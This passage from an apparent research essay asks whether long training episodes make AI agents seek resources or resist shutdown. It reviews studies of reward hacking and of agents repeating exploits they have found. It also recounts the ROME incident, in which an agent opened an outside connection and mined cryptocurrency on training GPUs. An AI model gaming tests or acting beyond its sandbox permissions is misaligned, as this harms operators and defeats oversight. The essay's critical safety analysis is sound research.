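*SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in programming, where its measure of reward hacking grows with the size of the program the agent has to write. As a program grows, the number of connections between its parts increases faster than the number of tests for individual features, so more faults can go unnoticed. More capable models hacked less on this measure, whereas we would expect them to hack more if greater capability mainly made agents better at gaming their tests.

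Long attempts also give an agent time to discover an exploit and repeat it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) ran three models through 20 series of games each, and the models could remember earlier games in the same series. They often needed several games to find the exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The models' weights don't change during the test, so the repetition comes from the context. Some of it may also reflect differences between series, since a series in which the exploit is easy to find will tend to have both a first use and a second.

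*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) varies the training horizon of terminal agents from 4K to 16K. Agents trained at the shortest horizon gave up too early, those trained at about 12K persisted usefully, and those trained at 16K often went on too long. On one task involving the text editor Vim, the 8K agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13.0 rounds of interaction, while the 16K agent succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23.1.

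The failures suggest a habit of continuing to work more than the pursuit of a goal. In a web-scraping task, the 16K agent often had a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem. An agent that was good at pursuing success would have stopped while the script worked. The same persistence helped on tasks that required recovery from errors. The individual comparisons are weak because each task had only eight attempts. Persistence with a task is also very different from resisting shutdown.

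To test the third premise directly, researchers could train the same model on the same tasks with different episode lengths, then compare how often the resulting agents seek resources or avoid interruption. *ShutdownMod* (2026) provides a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown test, so they could interrupt each agent at the same point in the same attempt.

### Unrequested actions in ROME's training

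One report of apparent resource-seeking comes from the training of ROME, an open-source software agent. According to *Let It Flow*, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code.

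The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. In one case, it set up a remote connection from a training server to an outside machine. It also used some of the GPUs provided for training to mine cryptocurrency. The task instructions did not include these actions, and the agent did not need them to complete the tasks.

This is stronger evidence than a written answer to a scenario, because the agent acted on real systems. It also shows that a training sandbox may be less sealed than its designers intend. If the agent can get out, we can't rely for safety on the argument that it has nothing to gain outside.

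The team describes the behaviour as an instrumental side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning, but the evidence doesn't establish this. An instrumental action helps achieve another goal, and mining cryptocurrency doesn't help fix a bug. If anything, it takes computing power away. With an outcome reward, an action that makes no difference to success gets no credit on average, so the reward alone doesn't explain why training would make mining more common. The agent might have copied the behaviour from its earlier training data, or tried it at random in attempts that happened to succeed, which reinforced it.

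To find out whether reinforcement learning made such actions more likely, the team would need a comparison run. The team could give the model from just before reinforcement learning the same tasks and permissions, then count its violations per turn. Comparing agents trained on short and long episodes could test the effect of episode length. *Let It Flow* does not report violations per turn in its account of the incidents.

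Counting per turn matters because longer attempts give an agent more opportunities to take an unauthorised action. If an agent has a fixed 1 in 10,000 chance of taking one at each turn, about 0.1% of its 10-turn attempts will contain one, compared with about 2% of its 200-turn attempts. Counted per attempt, the longer attempts would look about twenty times as dangerous even if training on them had not changed the agent's behaviour.
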